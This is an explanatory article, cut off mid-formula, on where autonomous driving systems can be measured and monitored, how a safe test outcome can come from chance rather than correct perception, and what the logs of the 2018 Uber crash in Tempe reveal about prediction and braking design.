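# Observability points and run-time indicators in autonomous driving: detecting defects and near-accidents

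## How a driving system is built and where it can be measured

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver supervising. Some of these systems already carry passengers every day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But a trip that ends without a collision proves little about how the software behaved. Someone watching from the pavement may not be able to tell whether the software detected a cyclist at a junction and slowed the car, or missed the cyclist completely and the cyclist happened to cross two seconds after the car had passed.

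Engineers take measurements partly inside the software and partly in the scene around the car. An *observability point* is a place in the system where they can read a meaningful intermediate result, such as the list of detected objects. A *run-time indicator* is a quantity they measure while the vehicle drives that reflects how well the vehicle, or some part of it, is working. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) argues for building observability points into systems that rely on machine learning, to help ensure that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". Such systems often have no written design to inspect, because their requirements are implicit in the training data.

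### One cyclist, from sensors to steering

The number of observability points in a system depends on how its software divides up the work. The traditional division is a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces this pipeline from sensing through perception and prediction to planning and control, with a localisation step that fixes the car's position on a map. Autoware, an open-source driving system, follows this pattern and documents the messages that pass between its modules, so it is a convenient system for tracing how one obstacle is handled. Suppose a cyclist rides out of a side street about forty metres ahead.

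The sensors first record the cyclist as raw data, in the form of a cluster of lidar points (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), a patch of camera pixels and possibly a radar echo. Autoware's *Perception* page lists the combined point cloud and the camera images among the inputs. None of this data is labelled "cyclist", but a recording made at this point can show whether the sensors captured the cyclist at all, which matters if a truck blocked the view or the lens was dirty.

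Detectors, many of them neural networks, then convert points and pixels into objects. A detected object can have a class, a size, an orientation and an existence probability, which is the software's estimate of how likely the object is to be real. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes a tracker that accepts up to twelve detection inputs at once, with settings for which of these values to trust from each input.

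The tracker links detections over time, gives the cyclist an identity number and estimates the cyclist's velocity. Autoware also uses the tracks to keep objects in the list when a detector briefly misses them. This steadies the driving, but an engineer who reads the object list only after tracking may never notice that the detector lost the cyclist in three frames out of ten.

Prediction adds possible future paths, each with a confidence. The cyclist might get one path straight across the road and another that turns into the car's lane. The message to the planner contains these paths and their confidences, along with the cyclist's position and speed and the uncertainty of each. Autoware also sends the planner two cruder descriptions of the scene, the lidar points that do not belong to the ground and an occupancy grid. The grid is a map of small cells, each with a probability that it holds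 an obstacle, and cells that the sensors cannot reach count as unknown. A cyclist whom no detector recognises may therefore still show up as lidar points above the road that match no detected object.

The planner's main output is a trajectory, a series of positions with speeds and accelerations. Autoware's *Planning* page also lists "planning factors", messages that give the reason a module stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle. If the car brakes just as the cyclist emerges, the planning factors help to show whether it braked for the cyclist or only by chance, because a traffic light had turned amber.

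The last stage outputs commands, which Autoware's *Control* page lists as a steering angle and its rate of change, a target velocity, an acceleration and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These commands contain no information about the cyclist, so a target deceleration of three metres per second squared doesn't show why the car is braking.

With readings at every step, engineers can try to find which module went wrong first, but this is difficult. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that a single scenario may invoke each module hundreds or thousands of times, and that every output changes what the sensors pick up next. So a mistake that an engineer sees may have begun many cycles earlier.

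### What a monitor can read

A *monitor* is software or hardware that watches the driving system and raises an alarm, records data or intervenes. Driving components fall into three types, depending on what a monitor can read. A *functional component* has a stated function, so a monitor can check its output against that function. A *grey-box component* is a learned component in which a monitor can read some internal or intermediate signals, but not the full path from input to output. A *black-box component* is one in which a monitor can read only the inputs and final outputs.

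These labels describe access, and a neural network can fall under any of them. A neural detector specified to list every road user within range is functional at its output, even if its layers are opaque, because anyone with a more accurate list can check it. Autoware lets users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one that produces the same types of output. The trajectory is still as readable as before, but how the planner reached it is harder to trace.

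*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a good example of a partly readable design. UniAD tracks, maps, forecasts and plans inside one network, with all these tasks chosen and arranged to serve the final plan. An engineer can decode from it a track for the cyclist, several possible future trajectories, and a forecast of which patches of road the cyclist will occupy. But the modules exchange "queries" rather than these readable results. Queries are learned vectors of numbers that carry more information than a box drawn around an object. The planner also directly uses a hidden layer that encodes the whole scene from above. The cyclist could therefore influence the plan even if missing from the track list, and being on the list does not guarantee much influence.

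UniAD's final step is easier to check. The network proposes a path τ̂, and an optimiser then picks the path τ that minimises

λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖₂ + λ_obs · Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The first term penalises departures from the proposal, the second penalises positions close to cells that the occupancy forecast Ô marks as occupied at time t, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. A monitor could log both the proposed and the corrected path. A large correction beside the cyclist would suggest that the network's proposal passed too close to the cyclist.

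Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) removed these divisions in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their Nvidia network, later called *PilotNet*, maps the pixels of one front-facing camera directly to a steering command. Its only training signal was the steering angle that human drivers chose. Of its nine layers, five extract features and three steer, according to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), but training leaves no hard boundary between the two functions. The output is a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. If that number changes when the cyclist appears, a monitor can record little more than the coincidence.

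| Stage | Modular system (Autoware) | Partly readable network (UniAD) | Single network (PilotNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Lidar points, camera images, radar objects | Images from several cameras | Image from one camera |
| Detection and tracking | Class, existence probability, identity, velocity | Decoded track, while hidden features also reach the planner | No output with a stated meaning |
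| Prediction | Paths with confidences | Several trajectories and an occupancy forecast | No output with a stated meaning |
| Planning | Trajectory and reasons for stopping or slowing | Path before and after correction | No output with a stated meaning |
| Control | Steering, velocity, acceleration, jerk | None, since the network ends at a path | Inverse turning radius |

Other papers use these terms differently and inconsistently. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a network a black box because it lacks intermediate outputs. *MarMot* (2023) applies the terms to the monitor instead. A monitor that examines only the input images is "black-box", and one that reads attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that weighed most in the network's output, is "white-box". The same network can therefore have both black-box and white-box monitors.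 "End-to-end" is also used inconsistently. Shaw and colleagues treat end-to-end systems as black boxes, whereas Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count UniAD as end-to-end and stress that many such systems keep structured intermediate representations. From here on, the label always describes the driving component and depends on what a monitor can read. A network counts as grey-box once a monitor has access to meaningful signals inside it.

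Manufacturers disagree about how readable a driving system's internal workings should be. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a grey-box design, in which components pass learned vectors to each other and the model also outputs objects and road elements that help to validate its plans on board. Tesla went further towards a single network in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who granted that the modular approach "was so much easier to debug" but said that Tesla left it because codifying human values was so difficult. Waymo maintains that a pure end-to-end network is too hard to understand to earn trust. Axios'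 *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, because the safety standards it recommends favour a company with years of testing.

### Defects, near-accidents and the billion hours

A *defect* is a flaw in design, data, software or hardware that can cause unsafe behaviour, whether or not it has done so. A detector that tends to miss cyclists at dusk is defective even on evenings when no cyclist appears. A *near-accident*, or near miss, is an event without a collision in which a small change in timing, position or behaviour would have caused a collision. Neither implies the other. A system without defects can have a near-accident because another driver ran a red light. A defective system can go for months without a near-accident through success by chance, meaning safe outcomes that did not result from correct perception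 and a suitable decision.

*Lagging indicators*, such as collision and injury rates, measure harm after it has happened. *Leading indicators*, such as the share of cyclists that a detector misses, change before harm occurs, but using them assumes that the measured quantity is related to harm. Missing a cyclist on the far side of a motorway barrier, for example, hardly matters. Many leading indicators are also *proxy measures*, which stand in for quantities that cannot be measured on the road. A moving car has no true list of the objects around it, so engineers may track the model's uncertainty instead of its actual error.

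Collisions are much easier to define, but relying on them would require too much test driving. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical fleet of one million vehicles, each driven for one hour a day. If the public will tolerate one catastrophic failure per 1,000 days across the whole fleet, failures must be a billion driving hours apart. Showing this by driving alone takes at least a billion hours of testing.

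If failures occur independently at exactly the tolerated rate of one per billion hours, the chance of a billion hours without a failure is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a system meets the rate. Testers would need roughly three billion hours without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. Waymo's 200 million miles, at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, come to ten million hours, or one per cent of a billion. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version count only in part as evidence for the new one.

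Collision counts are informative about more frequent kinds of harm. After well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is evidence about the fleet's average performance, but the result would be much the same if the software contained a rare defect that had not yet hurt anybody.

### On board and across the fleet

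*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two uses for measurements from a moving vehicle. The vehicle needs some of the data in real time to make safe driving decisions, and engineers need data offline to find faults and extract real traffic scenarios for later tests. The first use allows only milliseconds, while the second can take weeks, and an indicator that works well for one may work poorly for the other. On board, a false alarm can make the vehicle brake hard for no reason with another car close behind. Offline, a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but the analyst can check predicted paths against the recording, which shows where a cyclist, for example, actually went.

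Waymo reviews its driving logs offline with the Critic, an AI model that searches them for poor driving. Waymo says the Critic covers the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week and leaves the most complex cases to human engineers. The company then generates better alternatives for the flagged events, retrains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation before release.

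Engineers used the *monitor/actuator pair*, a pattern suited to the on-board use, long before driving networks existed. The "actuator" is whichever component performs the complicated function, such as a planner, and need not be a motor or a brake. A second, simpler component, the monitor, checks each output against safety limits and overrides any that falls outside them. Koopman and Wagner recommended this arrangement for autonomous vehicles because it separates the most complex functions from simpler safety functions, to which established software-safety methods apply. The complicated component may then misbehave without causing harm if the monitor catches the misbehaviour and the vehicle has a safe action to take next. The vehicle needs such an action because it cannot just switch itself off at motorway speed.

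Autoware contains several checks of this kind. Its *Planning component design* keeps validation separate from the planning modules, to maintain a baseline of safety even when the planner changes. Further down the pipeline, its *Control component design* adds a gate that limits abnormal commands, such as sudden steering changes, and checkers, including automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. That layer is itself AI-based, so it loses some of the simplicity that made the older pattern attractive, and it must be verified too.

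A monitor's inputs also limit what it can detect. A monitor that checks the planned trajectory only against the object list will accept a path through a cyclist the detectors missed. Autoware's emergency braking uses both the objects and the unclassified obstacle points, so it may still stop the car.

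## Passing a test by chance: the undetected pedestrian

A car on a test track approaches a pedestrian, goes by at a safe distance and passes the test. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give several possible explanations for this result in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from their conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. The software may have detected the pedestrian and steered around them. It may have failed to detect them, and a partly random planner happened to choose a clear path. Or it may have responded to something unrelated in the scene, and the response happened to take the car out of the pedestrian's way.

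A randomised planner typically draws many candidate paths, discards those that run into known obstacles and picks the best of the rest. A pedestrian missing from the object list rules out no paths, so chance determines whether the chosen path crosses the spot where they are standing. The planner may choose a different path if testers run the same scene again. Detection can be just as unstable. Koopman and colleagues note that a detector may find a pedestrian in one image and miss them in another that a human could not tell apart from the first, and that slight haze or poor focus can cause such misses.

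The observability points that Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2018 are meant to separate these explanations. By reading the object list, testers can check whether the pedestrian was on it, in roughly the right place and early enough for the car to brake. If not, they can record a perception failure even though the car hit nobody. Koopman and Wagner wanted developers to run separate checks of the requirements, the simulated environment, the correctness and robustness of the driving software, and the choice of scenarios. They also wanted more realistic tests to check the assumptions behind less realistic ones. For example, if a simulator gives the planner a perfect object list, track tests should measure how far the real list falls short.

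Koopman and colleagues discuss the lucky pass in terms of *legibility*, roughly how well people can follow why a system acts as it does. Koopman and Wagner complained in 2016 that machine-learned software lacks it. An observability point provides only modest legibility, since the object list shows that a network found a pedestrian but not how. Koopman and colleagues leave open whether a full solution would need explainable AI, the still difficult effort to make learned decisions understandable. They think a credible safety argument will probably have to show that the vehicle passed each type of test through safe operation and not by chance.

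### Two systems with the same score

The pedestrian example is a thought experiment, and invented figures can show why the distinction matters. Suppose testers drive two systems past a pedestrian many times on a wide street, and both systems always avoid a pedestrian they detect. System A detects the pedestrian in 90 per cent of runs. When it doesn't, the car still passes without contact 80 per cent of the time, because there is plenty of room. System B detects the pedestrian in 98 per cent of runs and hits them in the rest.

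Let d be the detection rate and l (for luck) the share of undetected pedestrians whom the car doesn't hit. The pass rate is then

P = d + (1 − d) · l

For A this gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98, and for B it gives 0.98 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. No number of extra runs on this street will distinguish the two systems by their collisions. Even a system that never detected anybody would score 98 per cent on a street where a car that doesn't detect the pedestrian avoids hitting them by chance 98 times in 100.

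The detection rate depends mostly on the software, while luck depends heavily on the street, the car's speed and where people walk. If both systems move to a narrower street where A's luck falls to 20 per cent, A passes 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 92 per cent of runs. B still passes 98 per cent, so A now hits the pedestrian four times as often as B, even though A's software has not changed.

Reading the object list would have exposed the difference much sooner. A has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 runs on the original street without a collision, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of detecting the pedestrian in every run. Nearly 99 per cent of 50-run campaigns without a collision therefore include at least one run in which A failed to detect the pedestrian and avoided a collision by chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need 149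 runs if they count collisions and 29 if they count missed detections.

In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) list five kinds of defect that a validation framework must address. One is a flaw in the test plan, which includes failing to notice when the vehicle misinterprets the world badly enough to impair safety. By that definition, a test campaign that looks only at collisions is itself defective. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman accuse the industry of promoting lower collision rates as the only safety metric that matters. The industry's position has some merit, since A and B are equally dangerous to pedestrians on the wide street. The collision rate misleads only when somebody uses it to predict what will happen elsewhere, as a company does when it expands to new cities.

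### Sound process, safe outcome

Process and outcome can combine in four ways. The counts below are the expected results of 1,000 runs on the wide street.

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The software detects the pedestrian and avoids them (A: 900, B: 980) | The software responds correctly, but the pedestrian stepped out too close for any car to stop (A: 0, B: 0) |
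| **Unsound process** | The software fails to detect the pedestrian, who happens to be out of the way (A: 80, B: 0) | The software fails to detect the pedestrian and the car hits them (A: 20, B: 20) |

On the narrow street, A's bottom row changes from 80 and 20 to 20 and 80. The top row stays the same, so it is the better guide to how A will do on a third street.

With a functional detector, an observer can fill in all four cells of this table if they know who was really there and can see what the planner did. With a black-box component such as the PilotNet steering network, the observer gets only the column totals, 980 and 20, which are the same for A and B. Physics helps a little with the collisions, because no software could have prevented the impact if the pedestrian appeared inside the car's minimum stopping distance and there was no room to swerve. For the runs without a collision,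 the observer has to replay the scene with small changes and check whether the car still avoids a collision.

A grey-box component provides only partial evidence of whether the process was sound. In UniAD, a missing track is a good reason to suspect an unsound process but doesn't prove it, because the planner doesn't rely on the tracks alone. The observer will therefore put some runs in the wrong one of the two rows, and would have to estimate the error rate separately.

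### Hidden sensor failures and memorised tests

An object list can also be correct by luck. Most driving systems use *sensor fusion*, which combines camera, lidar and radar data into one description of the scene. Suppose a defect makes the camera channel miss 30 per cent of pedestrians, while the lidar channel misses 1 per cent, and the misses are independent. If either channel is enough to put a pedestrian on the list, the fused list misses only 0.3 per cent, and a tester who reads it will think the system works well. If heavy rain then raises the lidar's miss rate to 20 per cent, the fused list misses 6 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 0.2 per cent if the camera channel had no defect and missed only 1 per cent.

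In good weather the lidar hid the camera's defect, just as the wide street hid System A's. To find the defect, engineers need an observability point before fusion, where they can read each channel separately. The inputs to Autoware's tracker are a natural place for one. The slides *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* (2023) propose sanity checks on individual perception components and a further component that combines their outputs while keeping disagreements visible. A disagreement doesn't by itself show a defect, because designers install several sensors expecting each to miss things at times. Engineers therefore need to check whether one channel misses more than the design allows for.

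Over-fitting to a test is harder to catch. A system over-fits when its developers tune or train it until it handles a fixed set of tests, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other situations. Koopman and colleagues compare this to cheating by memorising the answers, though it can happen without any intent to cheat. A team runs a simulation suite, fixes whatever fails and repeats until everything passes. Koopman and colleagues call the result the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. Just as repeated spraying leaves the insects that the poison doesn't kill, repeated testing with one suite leaves the bugs that the suite can't find. Some of these bugs may show up in situations that differ only subtly from the tests.

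An observability point on the test track doesn't help much here. The software does detect the pedestrian in the familiar scene, so the object list is correct and the run belongs in the top left cell. But testers can no longer infer much about the detection rate on the street from the detection rate on the track. They need new inputs, and the usual proposal is to vary the tests at random.

Random variation works only if it covers whatever the software relies on. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) observe that changing the geometry of a traffic situation may do little to expose over-fitting in the part that classifies objects. A pedestrian dummy that starts from a different kerb at a different speed still looks the same. They give a hypothetical example of a network that has learned from accidental correlations in its training data that shirt colour predicts whether somebody will step into the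 street. The test designers never vary shirt colour because it doesn't occur to them that it could matter, so their plan looks complete to them but leaves an important part of the software's behaviour untested. If the test always uses a white man of average build in neutral summer clothes, a pass demonstrates only a minimum capability.

### What the object list cannot settle

The shirt example also shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. The software detected the pedestrian correctly but made a mistake later, in prediction. A correct object list doesn't prove that the planner used it, or used it for a good reason.

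A third system, C, detects the pedestrian in 98 per cent of runs, as B does, but its planner responds properly to only 90 per cent of those detections. The process is therefore sound in 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2 per cent of runs. If an unsound process has the same 80 per cent chance of a lucky escape as in System A, C passes 0.882 + 0.118 × 0.80, or about 97.6 per cent, of runs on the wide street. Judged by the object list, C looks as good as B, but on the narrow street it passes about 90.6 per cent of runs, fewer than A.

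Testers can reduce this gap by reading more than one observability point. If the pedestrian appears on the object list and the planned trajectory starts to bend or slow a fraction of a second later, the planner probably responded to the pedestrian, although the two events could have separate causes. A reason recorded in Autoware's planning factors is stronger evidence. The surest check is to delete the pedestrian from the object list in simulation and see whether the plan changes. This is straightforward in a modular system but much harder in a network like UniAD. Some newer driving models write out a reason for each manoeuvre, but that reason is itself an output and may not match what caused the manoeuvre.

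Checking the list also requires *ground truth*, an independent record of what was there. Testers on a track have it because they placed the dummy, and a simulator stores the position of every object. On a public road, a list without a pedestrian looks the same whether the street was empty or the detector failed. A's 80 lucky runs in 1,000 are easy to count on the track, but in traffic most of them would go unnoticed unless another sensor or a later review of the recording revealed the pedestrian.

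Another objection is that some safe driving doesn't depend on detecting the pedestrian. A car waiting at a red light is no danger to the people crossing in front of it, whether or not it has detected them. A planner may slow the car beside a parked van because its map marks the space behind the van as unknown. If a child is standing there, the car never detects the child, but slowing down is still the right response to a space it can't see into. Classifying that run as luck would be a mistake, and a developer who trained this caution out of the planner to improve the detection score would make the car more dangerous.

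So a missing detection is evidence of an unsound process only where safety depended on detection. Testers have to decide before each run whether safety in that scenario depends on detection, and they should count other good reasons for a safe outcome, such as a traffic rule or a deliberate margin for hidden areas. Even the wide street, which was luck for A, could count if the developer restricts the vehicle to roads with generous clearance and shows that the clearance is always there. The clearance is then a stated assumption that others can check. In the example nobody had stated it, so nobody noticed when it stopped being true.

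### Tests that leave less room for luck

Another way to deal with chance is to design the test to exclude it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that a test should have reproducible results and objective criteria that leave no room for arbitrary interpretation. They judge a vehicle by its visible behaviour, which avoids a problem with requiring it to pass for the right reason. People have to interpret reasons, and Koopman and colleagues themselves warn that the people who diagnose a failed test bring the same blind spots as those who designed it.

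Li and colleagues use the term *false acceptance* for a loose test passing a system that should fail. They write that when many outcomes count as correct, passing "may simply be a matter of luck". In their example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. It passes whether it was watching the light or driving recklessly. A good test creates a condition that should make the car change its behaviour in a specified, observable way, and the car passes only if it does.

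For some scenarios they can calculate where a test stops being informative. Suppose the car under test is a distance xₑ from a junction, travelling at speed vₑ, and another vehicle with priority approaches at the speed limit v_l. The car can cross first without changing speed if the other vehicle starts farther away than

x̃ₐ = (xₑ / vₑ) · v_l

A car 20 metres from the junction at 10 metres per second arrives in 2 seconds. In that time, another vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres. If the other vehicle starts more than 30 metres from the junction, the car gets there first whether or not it has noticed the vehicle, so a safe crossing is no evidence that it did. If the car could cover its 20 metres in 1.6 seconds by accelerating hard, it could also go first when the other vehicle starts between 24 and 30 metres away, provided that it has room to brake afterwards. If the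 other vehicle starts closer than 24 metres, the car has to wait.

For the pedestrian, this means placing the dummy so that a car that keeps its speed and course will always hit it. A car then has almost no chance of passing by luck, and A's pass rate drops from 98 to 90 per cent. The test separates A from B as well as the object list did, and it works on a black box. But it doesn't identify why the car responded, so a car that brakes for the dummy's shadow will also pass.

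Making tests harder also brings the opposite risk of *false rejection*, in which a system fails a test that no car could have passed. In a manual analysis cited by Li and colleagues, other simulated road users were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous scenarios in simulation. Testers also need a rule for deciding between pass and fail, and a randomised planner may have several acceptable responses rather than a single right answer to compare with. Koopman and colleagues therefore regard the algorithm that makes this decision as itself safety critical.

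Even a well-designed test is of little use if its result doesn't carry over to similar situations. Li and colleagues examined two properties that would let results carry over. They call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard test means that it also passes easier versions, and *determinate* if passing a manoeuvre from the start means that it would also pass from any point along the way. They ran eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four modular and four end-to-end, and found that five were not rational. All four end-to-end systems had accidents in situations easier than ones they had already handled, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases in the scenarios where this happened. Apollo was the only modular system to do so, in 3.9 per cent of lane-change tests.

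The results for determinacy were worse. Seven of the eight autopilots failed the requirement for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed after braking from 30. At a junction with yield signs, the autopilot of the Carla simulator accelerated across safely ahead of another vehicle. When the researchers restarted it from a position and speed it had passed through during that run, it accelerated more gently and collided.

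Irrelevant changes could also alter an autopilot's behaviour. The same group had shown earlier that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after the researchers rotated the whole arrangement on the map without changing any distance or speed. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems, merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

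The percentages come from research systems in a simulator, so they don't carry over to commercial robotaxis. They do show that a pass can depend on details no tester would think to record, even in a test designed to exclude luck. Li and colleagues recommend building autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They think this is at least theoretically possible with traditional design methods, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system.

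## The Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS, which was still in development. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Unlike the pedestrian in the thought experiment, Herzberg was on the object list, under different labels, for 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

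The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, gives the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent it. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

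### The last six seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit. Herzberg came from its left, at a place without a crosswalk. In the log, "other" means an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted that the object would stay still.

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
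| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detected her and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Dropped her earlier positions |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Kept the label and used her history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and left lane, alternating | Dropped her history at each change |
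| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Dropped her history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept the label and used her history |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found the steering plan impossible and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
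| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged as the operator took the wheel |

At 3.6 seconds before the impact, the software planned to slow the car for a right turn at the next junction. The car then lost about six miles an hour, which a bystander could have mistaken for caution, so the speed column is misleading on its own. If Herzberg had set out a second or two earlier, she would probably have walked clear of a car that seemed to be braking for her, and the log would have contained much the same series of wrong predictions.

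### Four design choices

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted paths. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of the object's class. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, and a single position gives no direction of travel. So each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it treated her as stationary, at first in a lane that the car wasn't using. When she stayed in one class long enough for some history to build up, the goal was wrong, because the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

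The lane widths and positions in the final report imply that she was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. Two positions half a second apart would have differed by about 80 centimetres, mostly across the road, enough to suggest that she was crossing. Without her earlier positions, the software's plan 1.5 seconds before impact was to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

The second choice was to make no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software assigned them no goal. It could still predict a crossing from their observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The two choices therefore made each other worse. Uber knew about the hazard, since it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but it left the operators to deal with it.

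Uber also built in a delay it called *action suppression*. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed, the software held back braking for one second. Meanwhile, it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, though the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

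The jerk limit probably mattered even more than the delay. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and the car was only 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 29 and 35. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 miles an hour.

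The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This factory system could have served as the simpler, separate monitor in a monitor/actuator pair. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, slightly below the car's speed at that moment. But Thatcham Research, a British testing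 organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. But it objected that Uber had removed several safeguards without adding others to compensate.

### Why investigators could reconstruct the crash

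Because the system was modular, investigators could trace the error from one stage to the next. The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the classifier kept changing its label for her, and the predictor predicted the wrong path. Consistent with those predictions, the planner detected no conflict until 1.5 seconds before the impact, and the emergency rule then suppressed braking. A fix at any of several stages might have saved her.

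The log recorded each change of label and each prediction, but investigators needed Uber's description of the design to learn that a new label erased the object's history. The published log also does not show why the classifier kept changing its label for a person with a bicycle.

An end-to-end network like PilotNet would presumably have left camera images and a series of steering commands. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Investigators would have known that the car did not steer away from her, but not whether the network had failed to register her or had misjudged where she was going. They could have edited her out of the images and rerun the network. An unchanged steering command would have shown that she had no influence on it, but would not have identified a rule for engineers to correct.

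A grey-box network like UniAD would have preserved more, including decoded tracks and forecasts like those in the middle columns of the table, although its planner might not have relied on them. A network trained on sequences of images might never have had this defect, since discarding the history was a design decision. Modularity made the defect easy to find once investigators looked for it, and Uber already had the same kind of data from its earlier drives.

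### Indicators from uneventful drives

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalking pedestrians on their drives. If only one run in a hundred included such an encounter, the fleet would have recorded about 500 on this route alone. Many of those runs used earlier versions of the software, so they may not all have shown the same fault.

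The three run-time indicators that follow are untested inferences from the log's contents, and the NTSB did not propose any. Engineers could have computed all three offline from drives without incident.

One indicator is the number of classification changes per tracked object. The log includes the times of five changes to Herzberg's label, one of them at a handover from radar to lidar, and the label changed several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The software treated a relabelled object as new, so a count based on its tracks could miss these changes, and analysts would have to link the detections by position. Distant objects may often change label as the car approaches, so the count should focus on objects close enough to affect braking.

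Another is the prediction error one second later. If p̂(t + 1 | t) is the position that the software predicted at time t for one second ahead, and p(t + 1) is where it then found the object, the error is

e(t) = ‖p̂(t + 1 | t) − p(t + 1)‖

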